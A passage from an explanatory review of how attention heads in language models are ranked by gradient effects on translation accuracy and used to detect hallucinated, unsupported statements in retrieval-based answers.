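where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the likeliest wrong word. It is zero whenever the model is right, so only mistakes count. Maka and colleagues calculated the gradient of this loss with respect to the relevant attention weights and averaged it over the dataset.

In seven tests, the resulting ranking found the helpful pairs of head and relation with an average precision between 0.45 and 0.68. When the ranking used the usual training loss instead, which considers only the probability of the correct word, average precision was below 0.04 in six of the seven tests. Maka and colleagues tested only the most promising pairs, which cut the computation by more than 96% and let them cover 50 combinations of model, language and type of ambiguity.

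This comparison did not include raw attention as a ranking method, but Maka and colleagues separately tested the heads with the highest average attention. Many of these heads did not improve accuracy when forced to attend more. For two of them, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the attention from 1% to 99% and found no significant change in accuracy. Other heads may attend to the same words, making these two redundant.

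Some heads helped across several languages and types of ambiguity. But for pronouns and other gendered words, languages shared many more heads when compared by average attention than by effect on accuracy. Judging by attention alone would therefore overestimate how well the useful heads transfer between languages.

The target here was the model's accuracy, judged against known correct translations. But forcing a head to attend more shows whether it could improve the model, not whether its existing attention produced a given translation. The gradients were also much less stable for single sentences than for the whole dataset, and on a single sentence they could change sign as attention increased. They are therefore better suited to choosing heads than to explaining one prediction.

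### Detecting unsupported statements

Selected heads may also help to detect hallucinations, here meaning statements that the supplied documents don't support. Wu and colleagues noticed that when a model hallucinated instead of retrieving the needle, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token. Low attention to the source could therefore indicate a hallucination.

*AggTruth* (2025) builds a detector on this idea, summarizing only how much the newly generated tokens attend to the supplied passage. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at the sinks instead. The features that helped detection mostly picked out sinks with large value norms, which can influence many positions at once, although this did not hold in some layers.

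*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) comes closest to the head selection used in quality estimation. A separate open-weight model reads the source and the finished answer, and the method scores each of that model's heads by how well it separates faithful answers from hallucinated ones. The test data include RAGTruth, in which people labeled the unsupported statements. The detector also uses other signals, such as vector lengths and word statistics, so it is hard to say how much the selected heads contribute.

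The relevant layers differed consistently between types of task, so heads chosen on summaries may not suit question answering. Model size mattered less than one might expect, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters did better on RAGTruth than one with 8 billion. The detector doesn't use the internals of the model that wrote the answer, so it works on text from any model, including those whose internals are secret. For the same reason, its heads can help to show that a statement is unsupported but can't explain why the model that wrote the answer made it.
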